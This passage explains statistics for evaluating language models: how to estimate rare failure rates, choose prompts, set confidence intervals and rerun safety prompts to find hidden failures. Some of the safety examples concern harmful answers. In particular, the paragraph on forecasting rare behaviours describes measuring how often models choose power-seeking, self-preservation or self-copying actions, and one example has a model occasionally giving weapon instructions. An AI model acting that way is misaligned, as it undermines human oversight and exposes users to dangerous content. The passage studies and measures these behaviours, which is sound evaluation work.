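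Huang and colleagues tested ProEval on nine datasets with 16 models. The table shows errors in percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash on five of the datasets, after testing 1% of the prompts. In the last column, ProEval has no earlier results for either the model or the dataset.

| Dataset | Random sampling | ProEval, new model | ProEval, new model and dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
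| MMLU (law) | 6.3 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 6.2 | 1.1 | 13.4 |
| ToxicChat (safety) | 6.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| DICES (safety) | 10.0 | 3.8 | 26.0 |

In the safety datasets, the model judges whether content is safe, and it fails when it disagrees with human raters. The results therefore don't show how well ProEval estimates how often a model behaves unsafely. Each ProEval figure is also a single estimate, so some of the smallest errors may be due to luck.

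The paper claims that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer tests than its competitors to get within one point of the true rate, and often needs only one or two. A single pass or failure can't determine a failure rate to within a point, so nearly all of that accuracy must come from earlier models' results. This works when the target resembles those models. In one experiment, using results from unsuitable models increased the error by up to 100 times. ProEval's main safeguard is to group models with similar results on other benchmarks, and it gives no estimate if the target's group has fewer than three members.

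Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased in the sense that its errors cancel out over many target models. The proof assumes that the target and the historical models are drawn from the same Gaussian process. For one unusual target, the estimate can be wrong every time the evaluator repeats the procedure, whereas the corrected estimates from random testing in earlier sections are right on average for that particular target.

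To find failures, ProEval narrows the bank to prompts whose predicted score, plus an optional margin for uncertainty, is above a threshold. It then tests the most uncertain of these, which keeps it from repeatedly confirming the same weakness. It can also give another language model likely failures as examples and have it write harder prompts. Another version adds variety by assigning each new prompt a topic, and uses a bandit algorithm to learn which topics produce failures.

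With 100 tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash, searching the fixed pool produced failures in 30% of tests on GSM8K, compared with 7% for random selection, and in 48% on StrategyQA, compared with 17.3%. The failures found by searching were more alike in wording than those found at random. Written prompts were more varied. On mathematics, prompts written with topic guidance had a failure rate of 31.3%, compared with 7.3% for those written without guidance. On StrategyQA, the rate was 26.0% with topic guidance and 30.3% without, so the guidance doesn't always help.

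None of these percentages is the model's failure rate. The same model had rates of 7% and 30% on the same mathematics problems, depending only on how prompts were chosen. Search results are also unreliable for comparing models. Suppose two models each fail 50 of 1,000 prompts. The first fails prompts that historical models also fail, so a search that runs 100 tests finds 40 of its failures. The second has unusual weaknesses, and the same search finds only five. Comparing these counts would make the first model look eight times as bad, although both models have the same failure rate.

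Weighting doesn't help, because the search has no chance of selecting most prompts. A newly written prompt isn't in the bank, so it has no sampling probability there. The search does establish a minimum failure rate for the bank. If it finds 30 failures among the bank's 1,000 prompts, the rate is at least 3%.

An evaluator can turn this minimum into an estimate of the bank's failure rate by testing a random sample of the remaining prompts. Suppose the search tests 100 prompts from a bank of 1,000 and finds 30 failures, and the target then fails 5 of 100 prompts drawn at random from the other 900. The estimated rate is (30 + 0.05 × 900)/1,000, or 7.5%. The search covers only prompts that the target hasn't yet attempted. A later section discusses the separate problem of rerunning prompts to find hidden failures.

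### Predicting single outcomes

The most demanding goal is to predict whether a particular model will fail on a particular prompt. This is the aim of the Stanford competition mentioned earlier, which NeurIPS (2026) lists as the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition. According to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, entrants submit a prediction program, and the same model with two agent frameworks counts as two systems. The organisers randomly assigned whole benchmarks to training or testing, so a program can't have learned the difficulty of the test items from other models' results.

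The program also gets a few real results, called labels, for each combination of system and benchmark. The organisers score its predictions with 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 labels. They use only combinations with at least 80 items, and randomly split the items in each into one half for labels and one for scoring.

Candidates for labeling arrive one at a time in a fixed random order. The program can accept a candidate and receive its result, or skip it permanently. An early label is more valuable because it remains available at every larger budget, but the first candidate may not be very informative. On the smallest benchmarks there are only 40 candidates, so a program that skips more than nine can't collect all 31 labels. The program doesn't need to record sampling probabilities, because scoring uses a separate random half of the items.

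AIMS measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result. Always predicting 50% gives 0.25, and perfect predictions give 0. The final score for each combination is a weighted average over the six budgets, where the subscript is the number of labels:

0.1B₀ + 0.2B₁ + 0.2B₃ + 0.2B₇ + 0.2B₁₅ + 0.1B₃₁

In the organisers' example, the Brier score falls from 0.22 with no labels to 0.09 with 31, and the final score is 0.140. Half of the weight is on budgets of three labels or fewer, so the winner will need to predict well from descriptions alone or with very few labels.

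The competition has no final results yet. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open* lists a submission deadline of 20 November 2026. An earlier notice, AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026), listed an August deadline, with winners to be announced in September. Either the schedule slipped or the earlier notice was for a separate round. AIMS doesn't appear to have named winners for either.

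When results appear, a low Brier score won't necessarily mean an accurate failure rate. If a system fails 8% of a benchmark and a program predicts a 5% chance of failure for every item, the Brier score is 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.03² = 0.0745. Predicting 8% would give 0.0736. The 5% prediction underestimates the failure rate by more than a third, but its score is only about 1% worse. Rare failures also have little effect on the score. If a system fails 1% of items, a program that predicts 1% for every item scores 0.0099, so even a program that identified every failure in advance could improve on it by less than 0.01.

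## Rare failures and failures concentrated on few prompts

Most of the experiments so far used tests that models fail often. But a serious safety failure may occur on only a handful of prompts in thousands, and random testing can miss all of them. Predictions can also be very accurate without identifying a single failure. If the target fails 20 prompts in a bank of 10,000, a failure rate of 0.2%, then predicting that it passes every prompt is 99.8% accurate.

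### When 500 tests find no failures

Each random test from this bank has a 99.8% chance of passing, so the chance that 500 tests all pass is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they do, the textbook interval has zero width at 0% (see the first section). Over many samples of 500 tests, this nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time.

An exact upper bound avoids this. If the failure rate is p, the chance of 500 passes in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. The bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

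p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.6%, which is three times the true rate. In general, the 95% upper bound after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000, which is three times the number of prompts in the bank. At the harassment rate that Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT traffic, an evaluator would need about 4,700 random responses for a 95% chance of finding even one example.

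The table compares three ways of calculating a 95% interval from 500 random tests. The Wilson interval is an approximation designed for pass-or-fail data, and the exact interval is also called the Clopper-Pearson interval. The exact interval's upper limit is 0.74% instead of 0.6% because it splits the 5% chance of error between its two ends.

| Method | No failures | One failure | Coverage at a true rate of 0.2% |
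|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | −0.19% to 0.59% | 63% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.76% | 0.04% to 1.12% | 92% |
| Exact | 0% to 0.74% | 0.005% to 1.11% | 98% |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one and consider the exact interval too wide. But their main simulation used at most 100 tests and drew the true accuracy uniformly from 0% to 100%, so it is weak evidence about failure rates near 0.2%. In this example, the exact interval is no wider than Wilson's in the cases that matter most, and its coverage is higher.

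The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, doesn't solve the problem, because if all 500 results are passes, every resample contains only passes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared interval methods on samples of 15 to 100 results. On simulated pass-or-fail data, the bootstrap's coverage fell to 16.6% in the worst setting, while the Wilson interval's never fell below 90.8%.

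Adding a factor model's predictions doesn't help either, since CollabEval's interval also has zero width when the target passes every test.

### Accuracy hides whether predictions find failures

Predicting that the target never fails is right on 9,980 of the 10,000 cells, or 99.8%. Suppose a factor model flags 40 prompts, including all 20 failures. Its only errors are the 20 false alarms, so its accuracy is also 99.8%. But an evaluator could find every failure by testing the 40 flagged prompts, whereas the first prediction doesn't help find any.

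A better check is to rank the prompts by predicted risk and count how many of the failures are in the riskiest tenth. If the ranking is no better than chance, about 10% of the failures will be there. An evaluator can do this check before testing the target by treating historical models as practice targets. But the result is only a rough estimate when there are few failures. If 18 of 20 failures are in the riskiest tenth, the exact 95% interval for the share runs from 68% to 99%, so almost a third of such failures could be outside that tenth.

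### How much choosing prompts can save

Now suppose that all the target's failures do come from the riskiest tenth of the bank, where each of the 1,000 prompts has a 2% failure probability. The average failure probability over the bank is again 0.2%. Suppose also that the evaluator predicts these probabilities exactly.

| Method | Variance per test | Standard error, 500 tests | Failures expected |
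|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | 0.00200 | 0.20 points | 1 |
| Random tests, predictions added | 0.00196 | 0.20 points | 1 |
| Half of tests in the riskiest tenth, predictions added | 0.00039 | 0.09 points | 5 |

Adding the predictions to random tests narrows the interval by only about 1%. Even on the risky prompts, the target passes 98% of the time, so the predictions correlate only weakly (0.13) with single results. By the earlier variance formula, adding them removes less than 2% of the variance.

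Putting half of the tests in the riskiest tenth of prompts cuts the variance about fivefold. Each prompt there is five times as likely to be tested as under random testing, so each failure found there gets one-fifth the weight. The evaluator sees five failures on average instead of one, and the chance of seeing none falls from 37% to below 1%. Predictions can therefore be very useful for choosing prompts even when they hardly improve the estimate directly.

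### What one unforeseen failure does

The square-root rule would put every test in the riskiest tenth, since the predicted failure probability elsewhere is zero. In practice, the evaluator adds some uniform sampling, such as the 5% that worked well in most of Wu and colleagues' experiments. If the predictions are right, the standard error then falls to 0.06 points.

But with so little uniform sampling, a failure outside the riskiest tenth counts 20 times, as noted earlier. In a sample of 500 tests, one such failure adds 20/500, or 4 percentage points, to the estimate, even though the true failure rate is 0.2%.

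The estimate is still unbiased, because the low chance of drawing such a failure offsets the 4 points it adds when drawn. The policy draws each prompt outside the riskiest tenth an average of 0.0025 times in 500 tests, so the failure adds an average of 0.0025 × 4 = 0.01 points, which is one prompt's share of the bank. However, a single evaluation almost always misses the failure and very occasionally overstates its contribution by a factor of 400.

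Suppose there are 20 such prompts and the target always fails them, so the true failure rate is now 0.4%. In 95% of evaluations, none of the 20 is sampled, and the estimate is about 0.2% with a reported standard error of about 0.06 percentage points. In the other 5%, the estimate is above 4%. The nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about a fifth of the time.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. It warns that an estimate can collapse if the sampling method misses some of the ways failures happen, even when it finds failures more often. The paper concerns failures among the possible answers to a single prompt, but the weights behave the same way here.

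### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is to choose more of the tests uniformly at random. The table shows the effect of this in the same bank with 500 tests. The last two columns are for the case with 20 unforeseen failures. All errors are in percentage points.

| Share of tests chosen uniformly | Standard error, predictions right | Added by one unforeseen failure | True standard error, 20 unforeseen | Chance of missing all 20 |
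|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 4.0 | 0.90 | 95% |
| 25% | 0.07 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 78% |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 61% |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 37% |

A uniform share of 50% looks like a good safeguard against wrong predictions here. If the predictions are right, the standard error is about a third larger than with a share of 5%, but still less than half that of random testing. If they are wrong, the estimate is nearly as precise as with random testing. The default of 5% comes from correctness benchmarks, where failures are common and a single unforeseen one matters much less. Even with a share of 50%, most evaluations would miss all 20 unforeseen failures, and their reported intervals would still be too narrow.

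The evaluator can also divide the bank into strata, or groups, and fix the number of tests in each. With 250 tests in the riskiest tenth and 250 in the rest, one failure in the rest adds 0.36 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. The evaluator can then calculate an exact upper bound for each group and average the two, weighted by group size. If there are five failures in the riskiest tenth and none in the rest, the bounds are 4.6% and 1.5%, each with 97.5% confidence, and the bound for the whole bank is about 1.8%.

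That is worse than random testing would usually give. If 500 random tests produce one failure, the exact 95% upper bound is 0.95%. The combined bound is high because it doesn't use the prediction that nine tenths of the bank is safe, and the evaluator has run only 250 tests to check that prediction. The gain from choosing prompts depends on trusting the low predictions, so an evaluator who wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on them has to give up most of the gain.

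Bootstrapping the weighted results requires no extra tests, but if no unforeseen failure came up in the evaluation, none can appear in the resamples.

Intervals guaranteed to hold for any number of tests can be far too wide when some weights are large, as FAQ's interval was. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studied intervals that remain valid even if the evaluator checks them after every test and stops at any time. The number of tests needed depended on how wrong the predictions were and how unevenly the sampling rule spread the tests. No sampling rule was best on every dataset, and uniform sampling was competitive.

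### Predicting failures from weaker systems

The evaluator in these examples already knew which prompts were risky. Learning this is hard when failures are rare, because there are few failures to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found a way to overcome this problem for two kinds of simulated agent, a car that must not hit a wall and a humanoid that must not fall over. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes.

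They trained a failure predictor on earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often during training. The predictor takes the starting conditions of an episode, such as the track's shape or the initial posture, and estimates the chance of failure. The evaluator then draws random starting conditions and accepts each with probability √f, where f is the predicted chance of failure. It accepts 10% of conditions with f = 1%, and 1% of those with f = 0.01%. It then runs the agent on the accepted conditions and weights the results as usual.

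The predictor can still work if it greatly overestimates how often the final agent fails, because multiplying every prediction by nine doesn't change the relative chances of testing each condition. But the weaker agents need to fail under similar conditions to the final agent. Historical models could serve as the weaker agents in an evaluation matrix, even if they fail on far more prompts than the target does.

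The table shows how many episodes are needed, with random testing and with the predictor, for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of repetitions.

| Task | Random testing | With predictor | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
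| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The first two rows give medians over five agents, so the improvements don't exactly equal the ratios of the counts. Estimating the failure rate benefits much less than finding a failure, because an estimate must cover all of an agent's weaknesses, while a search can succeed by finding one.

Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning every starting condition that had caused a failure in training. On the humanoid, this typically found a failure in about 10,000 episodes, much faster than random testing. But one of the five agents didn't fail on any of these conditions, so the search had to continue at random. Similarly, an evaluator who tests only prompts that earlier models failed could conclude that a new model is safe when it has only learned to handle those prompts.

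They acknowledge that the estimate will often be too low if the predictor underestimates some failures. Training the predictor on weaker agents makes this less likely, since those agents usually fail more often than the final one. For the humanoid, they also used a form of nearest-neighbour prediction that raises the predicted risk of conditions unlike any in the training data. A similar method for prompts would direct more tests to unfamiliar ones instead of treating them as safe.

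As a further safeguard, they suggest running random tests in parallel and using the random estimate if those tests find several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. It protects against wasted effort more than against overconfidence, because random tests rarely find several failures when failures are very rare. In the bank with a true rate of 0.4%, 250 random tests would find one failure on average.

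### Measuring five-nines reliability

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) learn the risky region from the target model itself. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000 attempts. Measuring that rate with a standard error of one in a million would take about 10 million random tests.

The experiments used nine templates for school arithmetic problems, each with about 100,000 versions. The names, objects and numbers in a template are parameters with fixed lists of values. In one template, a farmer has a certain area of land and grows a certain number of fruits per unit of area. The three models tested were Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered each problem K times, and a problem counted as a failure if the majority vote was wrong or tied.

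Failures were often highly concentrated. In one template for each model, a single parameter value appeared in 81% to 86% of failures. For example, gpt-oss often failed to multiply by 2/7, and Gemini often got 35 × 43 wrong.

To find such patterns, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which adjusts a sampling policy in rounds:

1. Give every value of every parameter the same probability.
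2. Draw a set of problems, run the model on them and keep the failures. If there are none, draw again with the same policy.
3. For each parameter, calculate the share of failures with each value, weighting each failure to correct for the current policy.
4. Move each probability 10% of the way towards that share, and return to step 2 until there have been ten rounds.
5. Mix the final policy with 10%, 30% or 50% uniform sampling.
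6. Estimate the failure rate from weighted results, with a normal confidence interval.

The farming template, for example, has nine possible areas and 60 possible numbers of fruits, so 35 and 43 appear together in one problem out of 540. If every failure involved this pair, ten rounds would raise the pair's probability to about 45%, or 41% after mixing in 10% uniform sampling. Each failure would then count as about 1/220 of a failure in the estimate.

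The largest reduction in tests was for Gemini on this template, where uniform sampling needed 156 times as many tests to produce an equally narrow interval. This reduction depended heavily on the number of answers per vote.

| Answers per vote | Estimated failure rate | Saving over uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.870% | 1.06 times |
| 8 | 0.127% | 2.75 times |
| 16 | 0.095% | 156 times |

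Voting removes mistakes that the model makes only occasionally and leaves those it makes consistently. With 16 answers per vote, the paper's measures of concentration imply that at least 97% of the failures involved both 35 and 43. With 10% uniform sampling, the median saving over all combinations of model and template with results was about 2-fold for the smallest votes and 4.6-fold for the largest. On one template where Gemini's failures were spread out, there was almost no saving at any vote size. The 156-fold saving is therefore an extreme case, and it falls to 85-fold with 30% uniform sampling.

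The choice of policy also explains part of this dependence. The cross-entropy method aims to sample problems in proportion to their failure probability. Kim and colleagues describe this as the policy with the lowest variance, which is correct only if each problem always fails or always passes. Uesato and colleagues prove that when results vary between runs, the best policy for weighted raw results samples in proportion to the square root of the failure probability. If every problem has some chance of failing, sampling in exact proportion to that chance gives the same variance as random testing. Larger votes make results more consistent, so the method's target gets closer to the best policy.

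A majority vote is usually the wrong measure for safety because it can hide a rare dangerous answer. If a model refuses a request for weapon instructions in 15 runs and gives a dangerous answer in one, the majority vote counts as a refusal, but a user who gets only one response could get the dangerous one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well with single answers.

The savings also apply to very large evaluations. Each of the ten rounds used between 500 and 100,000 problems, so learning alone took at least 5,000 votes. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a round of 500 problems yields an average of 0.5 failures and often doesn't improve the policy. The paper's figures for the amount of testing required also assume that the evaluator can reuse the learning results in the final estimate. If fresh tests are necessary, as the published algorithm suggests, the evaluation could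 require up to twice as much testing.

The lowest nonzero failure rate measured was 0.017%, or 17 in 100,000. Nine of the 27 combinations of model and template had no failures, so the method had nothing to learn from and the researchers left them out of the efficiency results. For such cases they report an upper bound of 0.00053% on the failure rate, based on a million votes. But they created those votes by resampling stored answers to about 100,000 problems, which provide less information than a million new votes, so the bound is probably too low.

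This experience partly agrees with Uesato and colleagues, who rejected the cross-entropy method because their final agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples. The method worked for arithmetic templates because the models failed often enough within the budget and each parameter could be learned separately. A bank of unrelated safety prompts has no such parameters, so an evaluator would first have to label the prompts, for example by topic, language and style of attack. The method could then find only patterns that these labels capture.

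When results are graded on a scale instead of as pass or fail, an evaluator can estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits the probability of a particular harmful output into a product of larger probabilities. If a tenth of inputs reach the first score level, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on through five levels, the final probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. According to the paper, this approach is preferable to searching for risky inputs and reweighting them, which often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs and so gives an estimate of zero.

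### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A developer may want to know about failures that are too rare to appear in a test of practical size. A deployed model can receive billions of requests a day, while evaluations usually have hundreds or thousands of prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict these rare failures by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a small test set.

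Their method needs the failure probability of each prompt instead of a single pass or failure. In most experiments they calculated the probability that the model would give one specific harmful answer, or an important keyword in it, from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. This is much cheaper than running each prompt many times. They then convert each failure probability p into a score:

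ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. The method assumes that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share S of prompts with a score above ψ follows a straight line:

log S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts have higher scores. This line describes the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three shapes that the maximum of a large sample can approach under fairly general conditions. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. The riskiest prompt among n should have a score that about 1/n of prompts exceed, so setting S = 1/n gives the forecast:

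ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 1%. The value of −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides it by 1.5. If the line continues, the forecasts are:

| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
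| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 13% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 26% |

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts is run once. If prompt i fails with probability pᵢ, this chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). It can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. With 100,000 prompts that each fail one time in 100,000, it is about 63%.

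They tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the figure was 86%. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a short summary of the paper, reports only the 86% figure for these tests.

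Some of the other forecasts were far off. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the errors were below one order of magnitude, the rest must have averaged at least 3.5 orders, a factor of about 3,000. A simpler method, which assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous here than overestimating it, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

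Results were better in a smaller experiment closer to real use. The researchers ran 10,000 prompts at least 100 times each on Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked the responses for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Forecasts of the highest failure probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude. The experiment required at least a million responses, but an evaluator could use fewer by stopping early on prompts that are clearly not among the riskiest.

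In another experiment, the model chose between two actions, one of which was misaligned and involved seeking power, preserving itself or copying itself. The researchers varied the system prompt, which tells the model what role to play, and forecast the highest probability of the misaligned choice. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The forecasts again covered only one format, and a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its actions in longer tasks.

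The most serious objection is that a new kind of prompt may not follow the trend. Suppose one deployment request in 1,000 has the form of a legal contract, and the target has a 50% chance of failing on each of those. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none. Its ten riskiest prompts would then come from other kinds of request, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts might still be 13%, although about 100 of them would have a failure probability of 50%. The trend could still fit the test set very well, because the set would contain no contract prompts.

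That example assumes that the test prompts are a fair sample of deployment requests. If attackers invent new methods after release, even a very large test set might not include them. Jones and colleagues didn't study such shifts, and they extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests would take six. They suggest updating the forecast with requests received after deployment, which would help the developer notice a new kind of prompt once users start sending it.

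## Transient failures, repeated runs and grading errors

Forecasting failures in deployment requires a failure probability for each prompt, but a cell of the evaluation matrix usually holds the result of one run, recorded as 0 or 1. If the target fails a prompt 2% of the time, it will pass all of five runs 90% of the time (0.98⁵) and all of 150 runs 5% of the time. After five passes, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below 45%. After 150 passes, the bound is 2%.

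Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) note in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* that a model can give different outputs to identical prompts even when it always chooses its most probable next word, a setting called greedy decoding or temperature zero. Evaluators therefore can't rely on this setting to eliminate variation between runs.

### New prompts or more runs

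Suppose an evaluator draws m prompts at random and runs each one r times. On a prompt with failure probability pⱼ, the share of runs that fail has variance pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/r. The failure probabilities also differ between prompts, which adds Var(pⱼ). Averaging over the m prompts divides both by m:

variance = Var(pⱼ)/m + E[pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]/(mr)

Here E means the average over prompts, and mr is the total number of runs. If mr is fixed, the second term stays the same however the evaluator divides the runs, but the first grows as the number of prompts falls. New prompts are therefore better than reruns for estimating an average failure rate, unless every prompt has the same failure probability.

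The table shows this for three invented models that each fail 10% of the time, with a budget of 1,000 runs. The figures are standard errors in percentage points.

| Pattern of failures | 1,000 prompts, 1 run each | 200 prompts, 5 runs each | 20 prompts, 50 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails a tenth of prompts | 0.95 | 2.12 | 6.71 |
| Fails a fifth of prompts half the time | 0.95 | 1.58 | 4.53 |
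| Fails every prompt a tenth of the time | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With one run per prompt, the two terms always add up to the variance of a plain random sample, so the first column is the same for all three models. A second run on some prompts can distinguish the models, because two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). The runs would disagree on 0%, 10% and 18% of prompts for the three models respectively, and half of that share estimates E[pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)].

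An evaluator who wants to know whether one particular prompt is safe has to rerun it. Rerunning prompts also makes sense for estimating an average failure rate when the bank has no untested prompts left, or when a new prompt costs much more than another run of an old one.

### What an interval for a fixed bank leaves out

Wu and colleagues treat the bank's results as fixed, so their interval is only for the failure rate that one complete pass over the bank would record. A second complete pass would give a somewhat different rate. If the evaluator wants the average failure probability over the bank, the interval leaves out a variance of E[pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]/N, no matter how many prompts the evaluator has tested.

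Take the second model in the table and a bank of 1,000 prompts. The standard errors are again in percentage points.

| Prompts tested once | Reported standard error | Standard error for the average failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.85 | 2.93 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.71 |

The omission hardly matters when the evaluator has tested a tenth of the bank, but when the evaluator has tested half of it, a nominal 95% interval contains the average failure probability only 88% of the time.

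When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated their tests, 2.8% of results changed for Do-Not-Answer and 25% for TruthfulQA. These shares imply that this error is about 0.4 and 1.2 points (one standard error), respectively, for a complete pass.

An interval for the population rate, such as CollabEval's, doesn't have this gap if the runs are independent. It treats each tested prompt as a new draw, and the spread of the results already includes the variation between runs.

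### Failures that a few runs miss

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, compared a few runs per prompt with many. He ran about 225 safety prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024 three times each on four models at temperature zero. In 81.7% of the pairs of prompt and model, none of the three runs failed. The failure rate over all runs was 14.4%, so the models must have failed about 79% of runs on average in the other 18.3% of pairs, which means that most failures at three runs per prompt were persistent rather than transient.

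He then ran the same prompts 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Higher temperatures make the choice of words more random. Prompts that had looked safe often did fail occasionally. Models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two in their failure probability, and some changed places in the ranking. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 81.7% later failed, so it doesn't show how common hidden failures are.

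Broadwater also reports that the estimated failure probability rose with the number of runs, and concludes that testing with only a few runs systematically underestimates how often models fail. That can't be a general effect of adding runs, because if the runs are independent and the settings stay the same, the expected share of runs that fail equals the failure probability p for any number of runs. The number of prompts with at least one failure does tend to rise as runs are added.

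*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, a larger study he wrote with a second author, separates these two quantities. They ran all 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts on two small open models at temperature 0.2, first five times and then, in a separate experiment, 150 times.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that failed, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
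| Responses that failed, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The extra 145 runs per prompt hardly changed the average failure rate, so they were mostly unnecessary for estimating it. But they doubled the number of prompts known to fail for Qwen and more than tripled it for Gemma, from 84 after five runs. Stopping at five runs would have missed most of the prompts on which Gemma fails.

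Even 150 runs don't find every such prompt. Seven prompts for Qwen and eight for Gemma failed in the five-run experiment but never in the longer one.

### Choosing which prompts to rerun

Running every apparently safe prompt 150 times on Qwen takes about 738,000 runs. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* tests whether the results of the first five runs can be used to choose which prompts to test further. The researchers trained a model based on decision trees to predict failures from an embedding of each prompt and 35 simple features of its text, such as length and readability. They then used it to rank the prompts that had passed all five runs. The model was never trained on prompts with the same intent as those it ranked.

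For Qwen, 201 of the 493 prompts in the top tenth (40.8%) failed in the longer experiment, compared with 16.0% of all the apparently safe prompts. This is 2.54 times as many failing prompts as random selection would find. For Gemma, 40 of the 561 prompts in the top tenth failed, which is 1.87 times as many as random selection would find (95% interval 1.34 to 2.36). The ranking reduces the runs needed for each hidden failure from about 935 to 368 for Qwen and from about 3,930 to 2,100 for Gemma. An evaluator who only wants to know which prompts can fail could save more runs by stopping each prompt at its first failure.

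A much simpler rule, ranking prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed, did nearly as well. It found 2.40 times as many hidden failures as random selection for Qwen and 1.68 times as many for Gemma. A smaller test, with 313 prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark, had too few hidden failures to conclude much. With a safety instruction in the system prompt, there were only two, and the ranking found one of them.

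The ranking is useful for finding failures, but a low rank doesn't rule out failure. About 75% of Qwen's hidden failures and 81% of Gemma's were outside the top tenth of prompts.

### Sampling from an altered model

Measuring a failure probability of 0.1% on one prompt, with a standard error of a tenth of that, takes about 100,000 ordinary runs. Importance sampling can reduce this number. The evaluator draws k responses from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and gives each failing response x the weight

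w(x) = (probability of x under the target)/(probability of x under the altered model)

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by k. Evaluators use the same weighting when they choose prompts with unequal probabilities, but here it is applied to the possible responses to one prompt.

Suppose the altered model fails half the time, and every failing response is 500 times as likely under it as under the target model. Each failure then counts as 0.002 of a failure. A sample of 500 responses contains about 250 failures and gives an estimate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.0045 percentage points. Ordinary runs of the target model would need about 500,000 responses to reach the same standard error.

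Real savings are much smaller because the weights vary. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words, so small differences multiply. If the altered model makes every word of a 200-word response 5% more likely, the weight is about 0.00006.

The estimate is worst when the altered model fails in a different way from the target. Suppose the target gives one kind of harmful answer 0.01% of the time and another kind 0.09% of the time, while the altered model gives the first kind half the time and the second 0.01% of the time. In 95% of samples of 500 responses, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is about 0.01%, a tenth of the true 0.1%. In the other 5%, each response of the second kind adds 1.8 percentage points to the estimate. If the altered model could never give the second kind of answer, the estimate would always leave it out.

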